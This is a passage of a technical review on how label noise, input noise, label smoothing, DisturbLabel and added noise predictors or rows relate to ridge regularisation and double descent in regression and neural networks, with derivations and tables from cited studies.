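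Zero labels do better than random ones because they shrink the fit without adding label error. But 20 noise rows can penalise only 20 of the 50 directions, while ridge with λ = 20 penalises all 50 and has little more than half the error. The benefit of adding noise rows also depends on being near the interpolation threshold, where variance is very large. With 10 inputs instead of 50, adding the 20 randomly labelled rows raises the error from 0.18 to 0.22.

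### Flipped labels in classification

If the labels are +1 and −1 and we flip each with probability q, a true label of +1 stays +1 with probability 1 − q and becomes −1 with probability q, so its average is 1 − 2q. Under squared error, flipping therefore multiplies the average fit by 1 − 2q. Flipping 10% of the labels has the same average effect as replacing 20% of them with coin tosses, since half of the coin tosses match the true labels.

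If the classifier predicts by the sign of x'β, multiplying all the coefficients by 0.8 does not change any predicted class. Any change in accuracy must come from the random part of the flips, which adds variance.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, responds to flips differently. Let z be the model's log-odds for class +1, the logarithm of the predicted probability of +1 divided by that of −1. The loss on a label y is log(1 + e^(−yz)). If an input always has the clean label +1, this loss keeps falling as z grows, and no finite z is best. With flips, the average loss is

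(1 − q) log(1 + e^(−z)) + q log(1 + e^z).

The expected loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals 1 − q, so the best log-odds is log((1 − q)/q). At q = 0.1 that is log 9, or about 2.2. Label noise resembles a ridge penalty in this respect, since the penalty also keeps the coefficients finite when a linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly.

The amount of shrinkage depends on how certain the clean label is. A clean probability c becomes q + (1 − 2q)c, and with 10% flips the log-odds change as follows:

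| Clean probability of class +1 | Best log-odds, clean labels | Best log-odds, 10% flipped | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 0.46 |
| 1 | infinite | 2.20 | – |

Near even odds, flipping shrinks the log-odds by a factor of about 1 − 2q, as under squared error, but it shrinks confident predictions far more. Flipping also adds an average penalty of q·yz to the clean loss of each example, because log(1 + e^z) − log(1 + e^(−z)) = z. This penalty rises with the log-odds that the model gives to the correct class. It depends on the predictions and labels rather than on the length of the coefficient vector.

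### Label smoothing and DisturbLabel

With more than two classes, a label is a vector with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Suppose we replace each label, with probability α, by a class drawn uniformly from all K classes. The average label is then

(1 − α)y + α/K in every class.

Training on this average instead of on random labels is called label smoothing, a common way to make classifiers less confident. For ten classes and α = 0.2, the correct class gets 0.82 and each of the others gets 0.02. Cross-entropy is linear in the label vector, so for any fixed parameters the average loss over random relabellings equals the loss on the smoothed labels. Under squared error, the two losses differ by a constant.

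Random relabelling is therefore label smoothing plus random variation, so smoothing alone gives the same shrinkage without the added variance. *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2020) shows that for least squares with centred inputs, smoothing multiplies the weights by 1 − α. For linear classifiers trained with cross-entropy, it proves that the extra term in the smoothed loss is smallest when all the weights are zero. The paper compares this term to a ridge penalty but leaves the formal relationship open. The earlier formula gives that relationship for squared error, where smoothing penalises ‖Xβ‖² with weight κ = α/(1 − α).

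Before that, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *DisturbLabel*, had proposed random relabelling as a deliberate regulariser for image classifiers. DisturbLabel replaces each label with probability α by a uniformly drawn class, and it draws again every time an image comes up in training. Their error rates for a small convolutional network called LeNet, without data augmentation, were:

| Regulariser | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | CIFAR-100 (100 kinds) |
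|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 22.50% | 56.72% |
| DisturbLabel | 0.66% | 20.26% | 51.83% |
| Dropout | 0.68% | 19.42% | 49.08% |
| Both | 0.63% | 19.18% | 48.72% |

Dropout switches off random units of the network during training. DisturbLabel helped in every column, though dropout helped more on both CIFAR sets. The gain on MNIST amounts to 20 of the 10,000 test images, but with only 600 training images, DisturbLabel cut the error from 10.92% to 6.38%. On ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million images, the error fell from 43.1% to 42.8%, but this result is harder to interpret because Xie and colleagues reduced the dropout rate at the same time.

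They did not consider DisturbLabel a ridge penalty, because in linear regression it adds the label errors multiplied by the inputs to the gradient, whereas a ridge penalty adds λβ, the coefficients multiplied by the penalty strength.

Xie and colleagues also trained directly on the smoothed labels and got nearly the same accuracy as with ordinary labels, while DisturbLabel did clearly better. The average loss is the same for smoothing and DisturbLabel, so the benefit of DisturbLabel in that experiment must come from redrawing the labels. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* makes the same distinction in theory, where flipping and smoothing agree in expectation but the randomness of the flips changes the course of training.

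Smoothing helps when some labels are already wrong. Lukasik and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels at random and compared accuracy on clean test data. With a 32-layer network, smoothing raised accuracy from 57.1% to 60.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 80.4% to 84.0% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet the gain was smaller, from 70.9% to 71.6% at the best α, and a method that models the noise explicitly reached 73.4%. The CIFAR networks already had weight decay, the usual form of ridge penalty for neural networks. Smoothing therefore improved accuracy beyond what this amount of weight decay achieved, although better-tuned weight decay might have closed some of the gap.

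Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, later found that the advantage of smoothing vanishes when label noise is high. If r* is the best smoothing rate for clean data with two classes, and noise has flipped a fraction e of the labels, they derive a best rate of

r = (r* − 2e)/(1 − 2e).

The formula follows from the shrinkage factors: the flips scale the labels by 1 − 2e, smoothing scales them by 1 − r, and the product should equal 1 − r*. With r* = 0.2, the best smoothing rate falls to zero when 10% of labels are flipped and to −0.33 when 20% are. A negative rate pushes the labels above one and below zero, which undoes the excess shrinkage. On several small datasets, Wei and colleagues found that the best rate became negative as they added noise.

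This seems to conflict with the gains that Lukasik and colleagues measured at 20% noise. A likely explanation is that the formula averages over the noisy labels, as if every input appeared many times in the training data. A large network is trained with a single label for each image, and it can learn that label even when it is wrong.

### Why a large model can undo the shrinkage

If a training set contains ten nearly identical images of cats and one is labelled "dog", a small model that cannot tell the images apart must give all ten the same prediction. The best log-odds for "cat" is then log(9/1), again about 2.2. A large model can tell the images apart, so it can lower its training loss by making the log-odds very large for the nine labelled "cat" and very negative for the tenth. The optimum was finite only because the model had to make the same prediction for examples with conflicting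 labels. Once the model can fit each example separately, the training loss no longer favours moderate predictions.

With squared error, the minimum-norm estimator is still linear in the labels above the interpolation threshold, so its average over many random flippings is still 1 − 2q times the clean fit. But any single fit reproduces all of its labels exactly, including the wrong ones. An analyst who flips the labels only once gets one such fit, without the reduction in variance that averaging would give.

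Researchers call this memorisation, and the random-label experiment by Zhang and co-authors is an extreme case of it. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a later finding that a large network's weights must move far from their starting values to fit noisy labels. Shrinkage would instead keep the weights small.

Networks vary in how many wrong labels they memorise. In the CIFAR-100 experiment by Lukasik and colleagues, the network trained without smoothing predicted the wrong label it was given for only 18% of the mislabelled training images, and the true label for 40%. With smoothing at α = 0.2, these figures were 8% and 53%. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) gives a reason why smoothing may help. If an input occurs only once and has the wrong label, a method that corrects for the average effect of the noise still memorises that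 label, whereas a smoothed label leaves some weight on the right answer.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives direct evidence that memorisation causes the harm. The researchers trained an image classifier on ImageNet with 10% label noise, added an output that predicts random labels, and penalised the network's ability to predict them. As they strengthened the penalty, the network fitted fewer of the wrong labels but still fitted most of the intact ones, and the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed. Here the wrong labels did not regularise the network, which needed an explicit penalty to stop it from learning them.

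DisturbLabel avoids the problem by redrawing the labels on each pass through the training data. An image with a wrong label in one pass will usually have the right one in the next, so the network has no fixed error to memorise.

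## Which noise in the inputs does act like a ridge penalty?

Random error added to the input variables acts like a ridge penalty, and so do extra columns of pure noise once the model has more columns than examples. The model's coefficients multiply both kinds of noise, but not label noise. The match with ridge holds only on average or in a limit, so a single draw of noise can be a poor substitute for the penalty.

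### Why input noise adds a penalty

Leave the labels y as they are and replace X with X + aZ. The entries of Z are independent with mean zero and variance 1, so a is the standard deviation of the noise. For any fixed β, the squared error is

‖y − (X + aZ)β‖² = ‖y − Xβ‖² − 2a(y − Xβ)'Zβ + a²‖Zβ‖².

Now average over the noise. The middle term vanishes because Z has mean zero. Each of the n entries of Zβ has variance ‖β‖², which leaves

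‖y − Xβ‖² + a²n‖β‖².

This is the ridge objective with λ = a²n, whereas label noise added only a constant.

The Gram matrix shows the same thing. It becomes

(X + aZ)'(X + aZ) = X'X + a(X'Z + Z'X) + a²Z'Z,

which averages X'X + a²nI, while (X + aZ)'y still averages X'y. The errors in different columns are independent and cancel off the diagonal, but on the diagonal each error meets itself and its square cannot cancel.

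If the earlier data, with a strong direction (s = 10) and a weak one (s = 1), has 100 examples, then input noise with a = 0.2 gives λ = 0.04 × 100 = 4. This is the penalty used before, and it multiplies the coefficients by the same factors, 0.96 and 0.20. The inputs have a standard deviation of 1 along the strong direction and 0.1 along the weak one. The noise is a fifth of the first and twice the second, so it shrinks the weak direction's coefficient much more. In general, the shrinkage factor is v/(v + a²), where v is the variance of the inputs along that direction. Statisticians who study measurement error call this shrinkage attenuation and usually try to correct it.

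The factor does not contain n, so input noise of a given size shrinks the coefficients by the same proportion however many examples there are, as random relabelling does.

Hastie describes input noise as a form of data augmentation, in which the analyst adds altered copies of the training examples. He says that to approximate ridge, the perturbations must have mean zero, the same variance in every input and no correlation between inputs. If the noise has covariance matrix C, the penalty is nβ'Cβ. For example, if the inputs are uncorrelated and the noise added to each has a standard deviation equal to 20% of that input's standard deviation, every coefficient is multiplied by 1/1.04. This is proportional shrinkage, as with relabelling, rather than ridge.

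Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, extend the calculation to any random alteration of the training examples, including those that also change the labels. The extra term in the Gram matrix is the average covariance of the altered features, and it typically penalises some directions much more than others. For instance, if the augmentation randomly blanks out inputs, the penalty on a coefficient grows with the squared values of its variable. Exact ridge is therefore a special case of the regularisation that augmentation can produce.

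### One fixed draw and endlessly redrawn noise

The derivation averaged the squared error over the noise before minimising it. An analyst who adds noise to the inputs once and then fits the model minimises one random version of that error. With few inputs and many examples, the two solutions are similar, because a²Z'Z is close to a²nI and the cross terms are much smaller. When p is comparable to n, the solutions can be very different.

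Independent standard normal inputs allow an exact calculation for one fixed draw. The noisy inputs are then also normal, with variance 1 + a², and the best prediction of Xβ from them is (X + aZ)β/(1 + a²). What this prediction misses has variance ‖β‖²a²/(1 + a²), and it acts as additional label error. For p below n − 1, the expected error on clean test data is

‖β‖²[a²/(1 + a²)]² + [σ² + ‖β‖²a²/(1 + a²)]/(1 + a²) × p/(n − p − 1).

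The first term is the squared bias from shrinkage. The second is the variance, and it still contains the factor p/(n − p − 1), which produces the double descent peak. The table uses 100 examples, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 1.25, with a² chosen so that a²n equals the best ridge penalty.

| | 50 inputs (a² = 0.63) | 95 inputs (a² = 1.19) |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1.28 | 29.7 |
| One fixed draw of input noise | 1.17 | 19.8 |
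| Endlessly redrawn input noise (ridge) | 0.46 | 0.64 |

Adding a single draw of noise to the inputs gives the same average shrinkage as a ridge penalty but little of the benefit. The noisy matrix still has n rows and p columns, so it is as close to the interpolation threshold as the clean matrix.

More copies help by adding rows. With k noisy copies of each of n examples, all keeping the original labels, the model has kn different rows to fit and generally cannot fit them exactly until it has kn parameters. Huang, Orbanz and Austern (2022), in *Data Augmentation in the Underparameterized and Overparameterized Regimes*, analysed this case for linear regression without an explicit penalty. They simulated 200 examples with five noisy copies of each. The usual peak at 200 inputs almost disappeared, and a new one appeared near 1,000. At 200 inputs, the noise part of the Gram matrix averages over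 1,000 rows and is close to a multiple of the identity, so it acts as a ridge penalty. At 1,000 inputs, the noise part has some singular values near zero and no longer regularises the fit.

In their main analysis, Huang and colleagues shifted each label to match its altered input, which requires knowing the true coefficients. They also ran the simulation with unaltered labels, which is ordinary input noise, and the error again peaked once. The peak at kn disappears only if k grows without limit.

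Gradient descent can approach that limit with little computation by drawing new noise at every step. Hanin and Sun (2020) show in *How Data Augmentation affects Optimization for Linear Regression* that such training follows, on average, the gradient of the ridge objective above. It converges to the ridge solution if the learning rate falls to zero slowly enough for the coefficients to reach that solution, but fast enough for the random errors in the steps to die out.

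Hanin and Sun also let the noise fade during training. With more inputs than examples, ordinary gradient descent never changes the part of the coefficient vector that is perpendicular to all the training inputs, so it reaches the minimum-norm estimator only from a suitable starting point, such as zero. Input noise shrinks this part. A step with learning rate η and noise variance a² multiplies it by 1 − 2ηa² on average, so over many steps it vanishes if the sum of ηa² is infinite. Hanin and Sun prove that if the sum of η²a² is also finite, training converges to the minimum-norm estimator from any starting point. Both conditions hold, for example, when the learning rate is proportional to t^(−0.6) and the noise variance is proportional to t^(−0.3), where t counts the steps.

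### A fixed draw with more parameters than examples

Above the interpolation threshold, one fixed draw gives a different penalty. The minimum-norm estimator on the noisy inputs is

(X + aZ)'[(X + aZ)(X + aZ)']⁻¹y.

The matrix in square brackets has one row and one column per example. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the noisy rows, and each row contains p errors, so the noise adds about a²p to each. The bracket is therefore close to XX' + a²pI when p is much larger than n. To compare this with ridge we need the identity

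X'(XX' + λI)⁻¹ = (X'X + λI)⁻¹X',

which follows from X'(XX' + λI) = (X'X + λI)X'. Apart from the aZ' at the front, the estimator is thus ridge with λ = a²p. Goto and Yamada (2025), in *Adding Noise to Reduce Noise*, give both results for a fixed draw, a²n below the threshold and a²p above it. Hastie and colleagues use a similar argument for data in which many inputs are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables.

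With 100 examples, 1,000 inputs and a = 0.2, endlessly redrawn noise acts like a ridge penalty of λ = 4, and a single fixed draw acts like one of about 40. Redrawn noise makes an exact fit impossible, and the penalty comes from the noise in the 100 entries of each column. With a fixed draw, the model fits the noisy rows exactly, and the penalty depends on how much the noise in a row's 1,000 entries lengthens that row.

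The aZ' at the front, which Goto and Yamada's limit leaves out, weakens the comparison because it adds a random vector to the ridge coefficients. When p is much larger than n and the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the squared length of this vector is about a² times that of the ridge coefficients. This ratio is 0.04 at a = 0.2 and 4 at a = 2. The vector's effect on any one prediction still falls as p/n grows, and averaging the coefficients over several independent draws of the noise largely removes it.

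### Bishop's result for nonlinear models

Sietsma and Dow reported in 1991 that input noise could improve a neural network's predictions on new data. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, gave the explanation that most later work cites. Bishop credits Webb (1993) with deriving the term that the noise adds to the error, and mentions a similar analysis by Matsuoka (1992) that treated the second-order terms inconsistently. Bishop's own contribution was to simplify that term to a proper penalty.

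Let f(x) be the output of a network, and add noise aξ to its input, where the entries of ξ are independent with mean zero and variance 1. If a is small, a Taylor expansion gives

f(x + aξ) ≈ f(x) + aξ'∇f + ½a²ξ'Hξ,

where ∇f holds the first derivatives of f with respect to the inputs and H the second derivatives. Subtract the label y, square, and average over the noise. To order a², the result is

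(f − y)² + a²‖∇f‖² + a²(f − y)Δf,

where Δf is the sum of the second derivatives on the diagonal of H. (Bishop's printed formula gives the last term half this weight, a slip that does not affect the conclusion.)

The second term penalises steep functions. The third is awkward, since it can be negative without limit and is expensive to compute. Bishop's argument for dropping it goes as follows. With plenty of data and a flexible network, the function that minimises the plain squared error is the average label at each input. The noise moves this minimum only by an amount of order a². At the new minimum, f − y therefore averages to something of order a² at each input, and the third term, which has a further a² in front, is of order a⁴. What remains is

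squared error + a²‖∇f‖².

This penalty belongs to the Tikhonov family, which penalises the derivatives of a function. The argument allows noisy labels, because the individual errors f − y need not be small as long as they average to zero at each input. Bishop distinguishes error in the labels, which the network averages over to learn the underlying trend, from noise added to the inputs, which produces the penalty.

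Bishop's theorem gives ridge regression when the model is linear. The first derivatives of f(x) = x'β are the coefficients and the second derivatives are zero, so the penalty summed over n examples is a²n‖β‖². This result is exact for noise of any size and any amount of data.

Outside that case, input noise penalises the slope of the function rather than the weights. For example, the network f(x) = wvx has one weight in each of two layers. The weights w = v = 1 and w = 2, v = 0.5 give the same function, so input noise penalises them equally. But the ridge penalty w² + v² is 2 for the first pair and 4.25 for the second.

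The penalty also depends on the loss function. For cross-entropy, Bishop finds that the squared derivatives are divided by f(1 − f), where f is the predicted probability. In logistic regression the derivative of f is f(1 − f) times the coefficients, so the penalty on each example is proportional to f(1 − f)‖β‖². This is a ridge penalty with a weight of 0.25 when f is 0.5 and about 0.01 when f is 0.99. Input noise therefore penalises the coefficients mostly through examples with uncertain predictions.

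How small the noise must be depends on the function. If f(x) = sin(ωx), averaging over normal noise with standard deviation a multiplies the function by exp(−a²ω²/2), which the second-order expansion replaces with 1 − a²ω²/2. At aω = 0.3 the two factors are 0.956 and 0.955, but at aω = 2 they are 0.14 and −1, so the expansion fails. *Noise Injection* (Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron, 1997) makes the general point that averaging over normal noise blurs a function as heat diffusion blurs a temperature profile, and that the quality of the Taylor approximation depends on how smooth the network is overall. Bishop's approximation is therefore least reliable for networks that have fitted their data with sharp wiggles, which are the networks that most need regularisation.

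### Noise predictors

Now leave X alone and append q noise predictors, collected in a matrix Z with n rows and q columns. Their entries are again independent with mean zero and variance 1. If q is at least n, the enlarged model can fit the labels exactly, and the minimum-norm estimator picks the coefficients β on the real inputs and γ on the noise predictors that minimise

‖β‖² + ‖γ‖², subject to Xβ + Zγ = y.

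For any choice of β, the noise predictors have to fit the residual r = y − Xβ. The shortest γ that does this has squared length r'(ZZ')⁻¹r. When q is much larger than n, ZZ' is close to qI, and this squared length is close to ‖r‖²/q. The estimator therefore approximately minimises

‖β‖² + ‖y − Xβ‖²/q,

and multiplying by q gives the ridge objective with λ = q. The noise predictors make it possible to leave part of the labels unexplained by the real inputs, at a price that falls as their number grows.

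The matrix formula agrees. The coefficients on the real inputs are exactly

X'(XX' + ZZ')⁻¹y,

and replacing ZZ' with qI gives (X'X + qI)⁻¹X'y by the identity used above. Each additional noise predictor of variance 1 raises λ by about one, which is why Ullah and Welsh saw the coefficients shrink towards zero as they kept adding them.

Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, proved this by scaling the noise. They give each of the q noise predictors variance λ/q, so the total variance stays fixed as q grows. ZZ' then tends to λI, as W'W does for their scaled noise observations. For any given training set, the coefficients on the real inputs converge to the ridge solution with penalty λ.

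Together, the coefficients on the noise predictors fit the whole ridge residual, so the model matches the training labels exactly. It still predicts like a regularised model because each coefficient is tiny and the noise predictors take new, unrelated values on a new example. Their contribution to the prediction is a sum of small random terms, and the variance of that sum falls in proportion to 1/q. Kobak and colleagues prove that the predictions converge to those of ridge whether or not the analyst discards these coefficients.

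In their simulation, which had 64 examples and 50 weakly correlated inputs, the best ridge penalty was 31. They added q noise predictors, each with variance 31/q. As q increased, the error first rose, because the total number of columns was approaching 64. It then fell, and with about 200 noise predictors it was very close to the error of the best ridge fit. That is surprisingly few, since random matrix theory predicts that the penalties 200 such predictors apply in different directions range from about 6 to 76. The error evidently does not depend on ZZ' being an accurate copy of 31I.

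Kobak and colleagues also tried noise predictors with a fixed variance of 1. The error was then lowest at a particular number of these predictors, which an analyst could find by cross-validation. They call this an "arguably bizarre but viable regularization strategy". The shrinkage was too strong past that number, and the best additional ridge penalty became negative.

Adding noise predictors can greatly increase the error or act as a nearly ideal ridge penalty, depending on which side of the interpolation threshold the model is on. While the model has fewer columns than examples, noise predictors do not shrink the coefficients at all. Least squares remains unbiased, and the extra columns only increase the variance. With 100 examples, 50 real inputs and label error of variance 1.25, the expected squared error of the real coefficients is 1.25 × 50/49 = 1.28. Adding 40 noise predictors raises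 it to 1.25 × 50/9 = 6.94. With thousands of noise predictors scaled to match the best ridge penalty, it would be close to 0.46.

Using a finite number of noise predictors also makes the penalty random. Liao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization*, argue that this is an advantage, because random shrinkage has a smaller bias than ridge with the same average penalty. In a direction with s² = 1, ridge with λ = 4 removes 80% of the coefficient. If λ is equally likely to be 2 or 6, the penalty removes about 76% on average, the mean of 2/3 and 6/7. The claim about bias is correct, but ridge with λ = 3.2 also removes about 76% and adds no randomness. A lower bias at the same average penalty therefore doesn't prove that the estimator is better than well-tuned ridge.

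Averaging reduces the randomness. Liao and colleagues prove that averaging forecasts over repeated draws of the noise predictors makes the variance fall faster. *Getting Better from Worse* (2020) likewise builds an ensemble that averages minimum-norm fits, each using a new set of noise predictors.

### Converting one kind of noise into the other

Since input noise gives λ = a²n and q noise predictors of variance 1 give λ = q, the two have about the same effect when

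a²n = q, or a = √(q/n).

Goto and Yamada, who use both methods to predict stock returns, derive this from the singular value decomposition. Input noise multiplies the fitted values along each direction by s²/(s² + a²n), and noise predictors multiply them by s²/(s² + q), so the two factors are equal when q = a²n. With 1,000 stocks, a = 2 corresponds to 4,000 noise predictors, a = √5 (about 2.24) to 5,000, and a = √10 (about 3.16) to 10,000.

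These are strong penalties. Goto and Yamada standardise their inputs to variance 1, so at a = 2.24 the noise has five times the variance of the data. If the inputs were uncorrelated, each coefficient would shrink to a sixth of its least-squares value.

The conversion assumes fewer real inputs than examples, or noise that changes at every step. If the noise is drawn only once and there are more inputs than examples, it adds a ridge penalty of a²p, so the condition becomes a²p = q. With 1,000 examples, 2,000 inputs and 5,000 noise predictors, a would have to be about 1.58.

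### Input noise in random-feature models

The random-feature model, the kind of network that Belkin and co-authors trained on handwritten digits, lies between linear regression and a fully trained network. Dhifallah and Lu (2021) analysed how input noise affects this model in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*. They make k noisy copies of each training input, pass them through the random first layer, and fit the second-layer weights w by least squares with a very small ridge penalty.

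As k grows, the noisy problem becomes equivalent to a problem without noise that differs in two ways. The activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input, changes to a different one. And the objective gains a penalty ½w'Rw, with

R = c₁F'F + c₂I,

where F holds the first-layer weights, and the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the activation function and the size of the noise. Dhifallah and Lu call this a weighted ridge penalty. The c₂ part is ordinary ridge on w. The c₁ part penalises ‖Fw‖², the squared length of the coefficients that the network would have on its original inputs if it were linear.

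If the activation function is linear, c₂ is zero and c₁ equals the noise variance, so this is the familiar ridge penalty on the coefficients of the inputs. If each unit outputs only the sign of its input and the noise has standard deviation 1, c₁ ≈ 0.32 and c₂ ≈ 0.35. The ordinary ridge part, the c₂ term, therefore comes entirely from the nonlinearity. It matters more in wide models, because F'F leaves some directions unpenalised once there are more features than inputs.

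With finitely many copies, the interpolation threshold moves as it does in linear regression. Dhifallah and Lu simulated a classification problem with 1,000 examples, 500 inputs and 10% of the labels flipped, and added input noise of standard deviation 0.5. Without input noise, test error peaked at 1,000 features. With k noisy copies of each example, the peak moved to 1,000k features, and below that point test error was lower than without input noise. In a simulation with 700 examples, 180 copies were enough to match the predicted limit closely.

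Even in the limit, input noise does not always remove double descent. In Dhifallah and Lu's regression simulations, test error fell steadily with the number of features when the activation function was ReLU or a step function, but not when it was SoftPlus, a smooth version of ReLU. In a classification problem with SoftPlus, the error still rose after its first minimum when the noise had standard deviation 0.5, but not when it had standard deviation 4. The noise level therefore needs tuning, like λ in ridge regression. In most of their examples, dropout needed fewer random draws than input noise to reach a similar error.

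Their theory relies on an unproved conjecture that the nonlinear features behave, for this purpose, like normally distributed ones with the same means and covariances, but its predictions closely match the simulations. Morisset and colleagues have since derived error formulas for random features with endlessly redrawn augmentation without using this conjecture. Their formulas do require features that change gradually with the input, which excludes the sign function. When the features could not represent the true relation exactly, augmentation in their experiments often reduced variance substantially without steadily increasing bias.

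## What do double descent experiments in linear regression show?

In linear regression, double descent appears when an analyst adds columns or rows of pure noise to the training data, and the added noise sometimes improves predictions. Errors in the labels, however, raise the peak in test error, and they do little harm to very large models only because these models spread the errors over many coefficients.

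### Adding noise predictors

Ullah and Welsh simulated 50 training examples with 25, 50 or 75 real predictors, which were independent standard normal variables. They fitted models with increasing numbers of predictors, adding noise predictors once the real ones ran out. They used least squares up to the interpolation threshold, at 50 columns, and the minimum-norm estimator beyond it. In the weak-signal runs, the true coefficient vector had a squared length of 1 and the label error had a variance of 0.25. The strong-signal runs used longer coefficient vectors.

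The test error fell a second time in every run, but it did not always fall below its earlier minimum. With 25 real predictors, the best model was below the threshold. With 50, the best model was usually above it, and with 75 it was clearly above it.

A closed formula reproduces this pattern. A noise predictor is an input whose true coefficient is zero, so the double descent formula that Belkin and colleagues proved applies with nothing omitted. If the model has p columns in total, including all the real predictors, and p is at least n + 2, the expected test error is

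‖β‖²(1 − n/p) + σ²(1 + n/(p − n − 1)).

The table applies the formula and its counterpart for smaller models to the weak-signal runs, assuming all the real predictors have equal coefficients. The last column gives the approximate error of ridge regression on the real predictors alone, with the best λ.

| Real predictors | Lowest error below the threshold | Lowest error above the threshold | Best ridge |
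|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.51 (25 columns) | 1.00 (102 columns) | 0.43 |
| 50 | 1.25 (no columns) | 1.00 (102 columns) | 0.64 |
| 75 | 1.25 (no columns) | 1.00 (102 columns) | 0.79 |

A stronger signal moves the second minimum closer to the threshold. With 50 real predictors and a coefficient vector of squared length 9, the minimum is at 61 columns, where the error is 3.1, compared with 9.25 for predicting zero everywhere.

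The test error curve starts and ends at the same height. A model with no columns predicts the average label, which is zero here, so its error is ‖β‖² + σ², or 1.25 in the weak-signal runs. As p grows without limit, n/p and n/(p − n − 1) both go to zero, and the formula again gives ‖β‖² + σ². The many noise predictors shrink the real coefficients to almost zero, and their own contributions to a new prediction cancel out, so the model again predicts the average label.

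Ullah and Welsh explain double descent by the error having the same value, ‖β‖² + σ², at both ends of the curve. Near the threshold the error rises far above this value, so it must come down again to reach its limit. This second descent may not bring the error below that of predicting zero. Hastie and colleagues show that if ‖β‖² is no larger than σ², every model size above the threshold has a higher error than predicting zero. In the weak-signal runs, where ‖β‖² is four times σ², the minimum-norm model has a lower error than predicting zero only with more than 68 columns.

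### How the coefficients shrink

For independent standard normal inputs, the average minimum-norm coefficient is n/p times the true one, because the n training rows span that share of the p dimensions. Ullah and Welsh plotted the coefficients from 1,000 simulations with 50 real predictors and 25, 50 or 250 noise predictors, for which n/p is 0.67, 0.50 and 0.17. Their plots show the coefficients moving steadily towards zero as noise predictors are added.

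Larger coefficients shrink faster in absolute terms, but the average proportional change is the same for every coefficient.

Ullah and Welsh also report that both bias and variance peak near the threshold. The peak in bias is probably an artefact of how they estimated it. Once the model contains all the real predictors, least squares is unbiased up to the threshold, and above it the squared bias is ‖β‖²(1 − n/p)², which starts from zero. They estimated the bias by averaging 100 predictions for each test example, but the variance near the threshold is so large that this average can still be far from its expected value.

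### Adding noise observations

In a second set of simulations, Ullah and Welsh fixed the number of inputs at 15, started with 5, 15 or 25 genuine examples, and added rows of noise labelled zero. The interpolation threshold is then at 15 rows. With more than 15 rows, the model has fewer parameters than examples, so it is below the threshold in the usual sense.

With 5 genuine examples, the lowest error came with fewer rows than inputs at both signal strengths. With 15 genuine examples and a strong signal, the lowest error came with fewer than 15 rows, so discarding some genuine examples worked better than using all of them with any number of noise rows. With 15 genuine examples and a weak signal, adding a suitable number of noise rows gave the lowest error. With 25 genuine examples, the best number of noise rows was larger for the weak signal than for the strong one.

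The average coefficients explain these results. If n₀ of the n rows are genuine and there are p inputs, the average coefficient is n₀/p times the true one while n is below p, and n₀/n times the true one after that. With 5 genuine rows and 15 inputs, the factor stays at 1/3 until there are 15 rows, so the noise rows added up to that point bring the model closer to the peak without shrinking the average coefficients further. Adding enough noise rows to get well past the peak, say to 30 rows in total, lowers the factor to 1/6. With 25 genuine rows, the model is already past the peak, and adding 5 noise rows shrinks the average coefficients only to 5/6 of their true values.

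Welsh (2024) concludes in *Double descent and noise in fitting linear regression models* that double descent can also occur in small datasets with simple models. A regression with 15 inputs and a few dozen rows is enough to show it.

### The rice data

Ullah and Welsh also looked for double descent in real data. They predicted the average grain length of 332 varieties of indica rice from 1,867 genetic markers on chromosome 3. They trained on 300 varieties and tested on the other 32, adding markers in their order along the chromosome, and repeated this for 100 random splits. The test error showed double descent and was lowest when the number of markers was above the threshold.

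This confirms that the pattern occurs with real, highly correlated inputs, but it is weak evidence about the role of noise. The error dropped noticeably just after marker 800 because the model gained new information from a marker that earlier research had linked to grain length. If this marker had been among the first 300, the best model might have been much smaller.

Belkin and colleagues show how much the order of adding inputs matters. In their illustration with 40 examples and 100 available inputs, the full model was the best when inputs were added in random order. They then let the squared coefficients fall in proportion to 1/j², where j is the input's rank, and added the most useful inputs first. In this case, their formula gives a minimum error of about 0.12 with 14 inputs, compared with 0.67 for the full model.

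### Is shrinkage or model size the cause?

Ullah and Welsh conclude that shrinkage, not model size, drives double descent. They argue mainly that noise predictors and noise observations both produce double descent. Noise predictors improve the fit when the model has more parameters than examples, but noise observations can improve it when the model has fewer parameters than examples, so a large number of parameters cannot be the common cause.

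This argument rules out the number of parameters alone as the cause of the peak, but not the ratio of parameters to examples. Both experiments vary that ratio, and in both the peak occurs where it equals one, because some singular values are very small there.

Adding noise predictors also changes the shrinkage and the distance from the peak together. With 50 real predictors and a weak signal, the best ridge penalty is λ = 12.5. Each noise predictor adds about one to λ, so by that rule 12 of them would roughly match the best penalty. However, the model would then have 62 columns for 50 examples, which is too close to the peak, and its error would be 1.58, worse than predicting zero. The best number of noise predictors is 52, which gets the model away from the peak but shrinks the coefficients far too much, so the best minimum-norm model in the table has an error of 1.00, compared with 0.64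 for ridge.

Explicit ridge is a better test of the role of shrinkage because it leaves the numbers of rows and columns unchanged. The best λ removes the peak for uncorrelated normal inputs, and Nakkiran and colleagues prove that any larger fixed λ does too. This supports Ullah and Welsh's emphasis on shrinkage, but their wording needs correction. Shrinkage produces the second descent, while the peak before it comes from a lack of shrinkage, since the factor n/p is one at the threshold.

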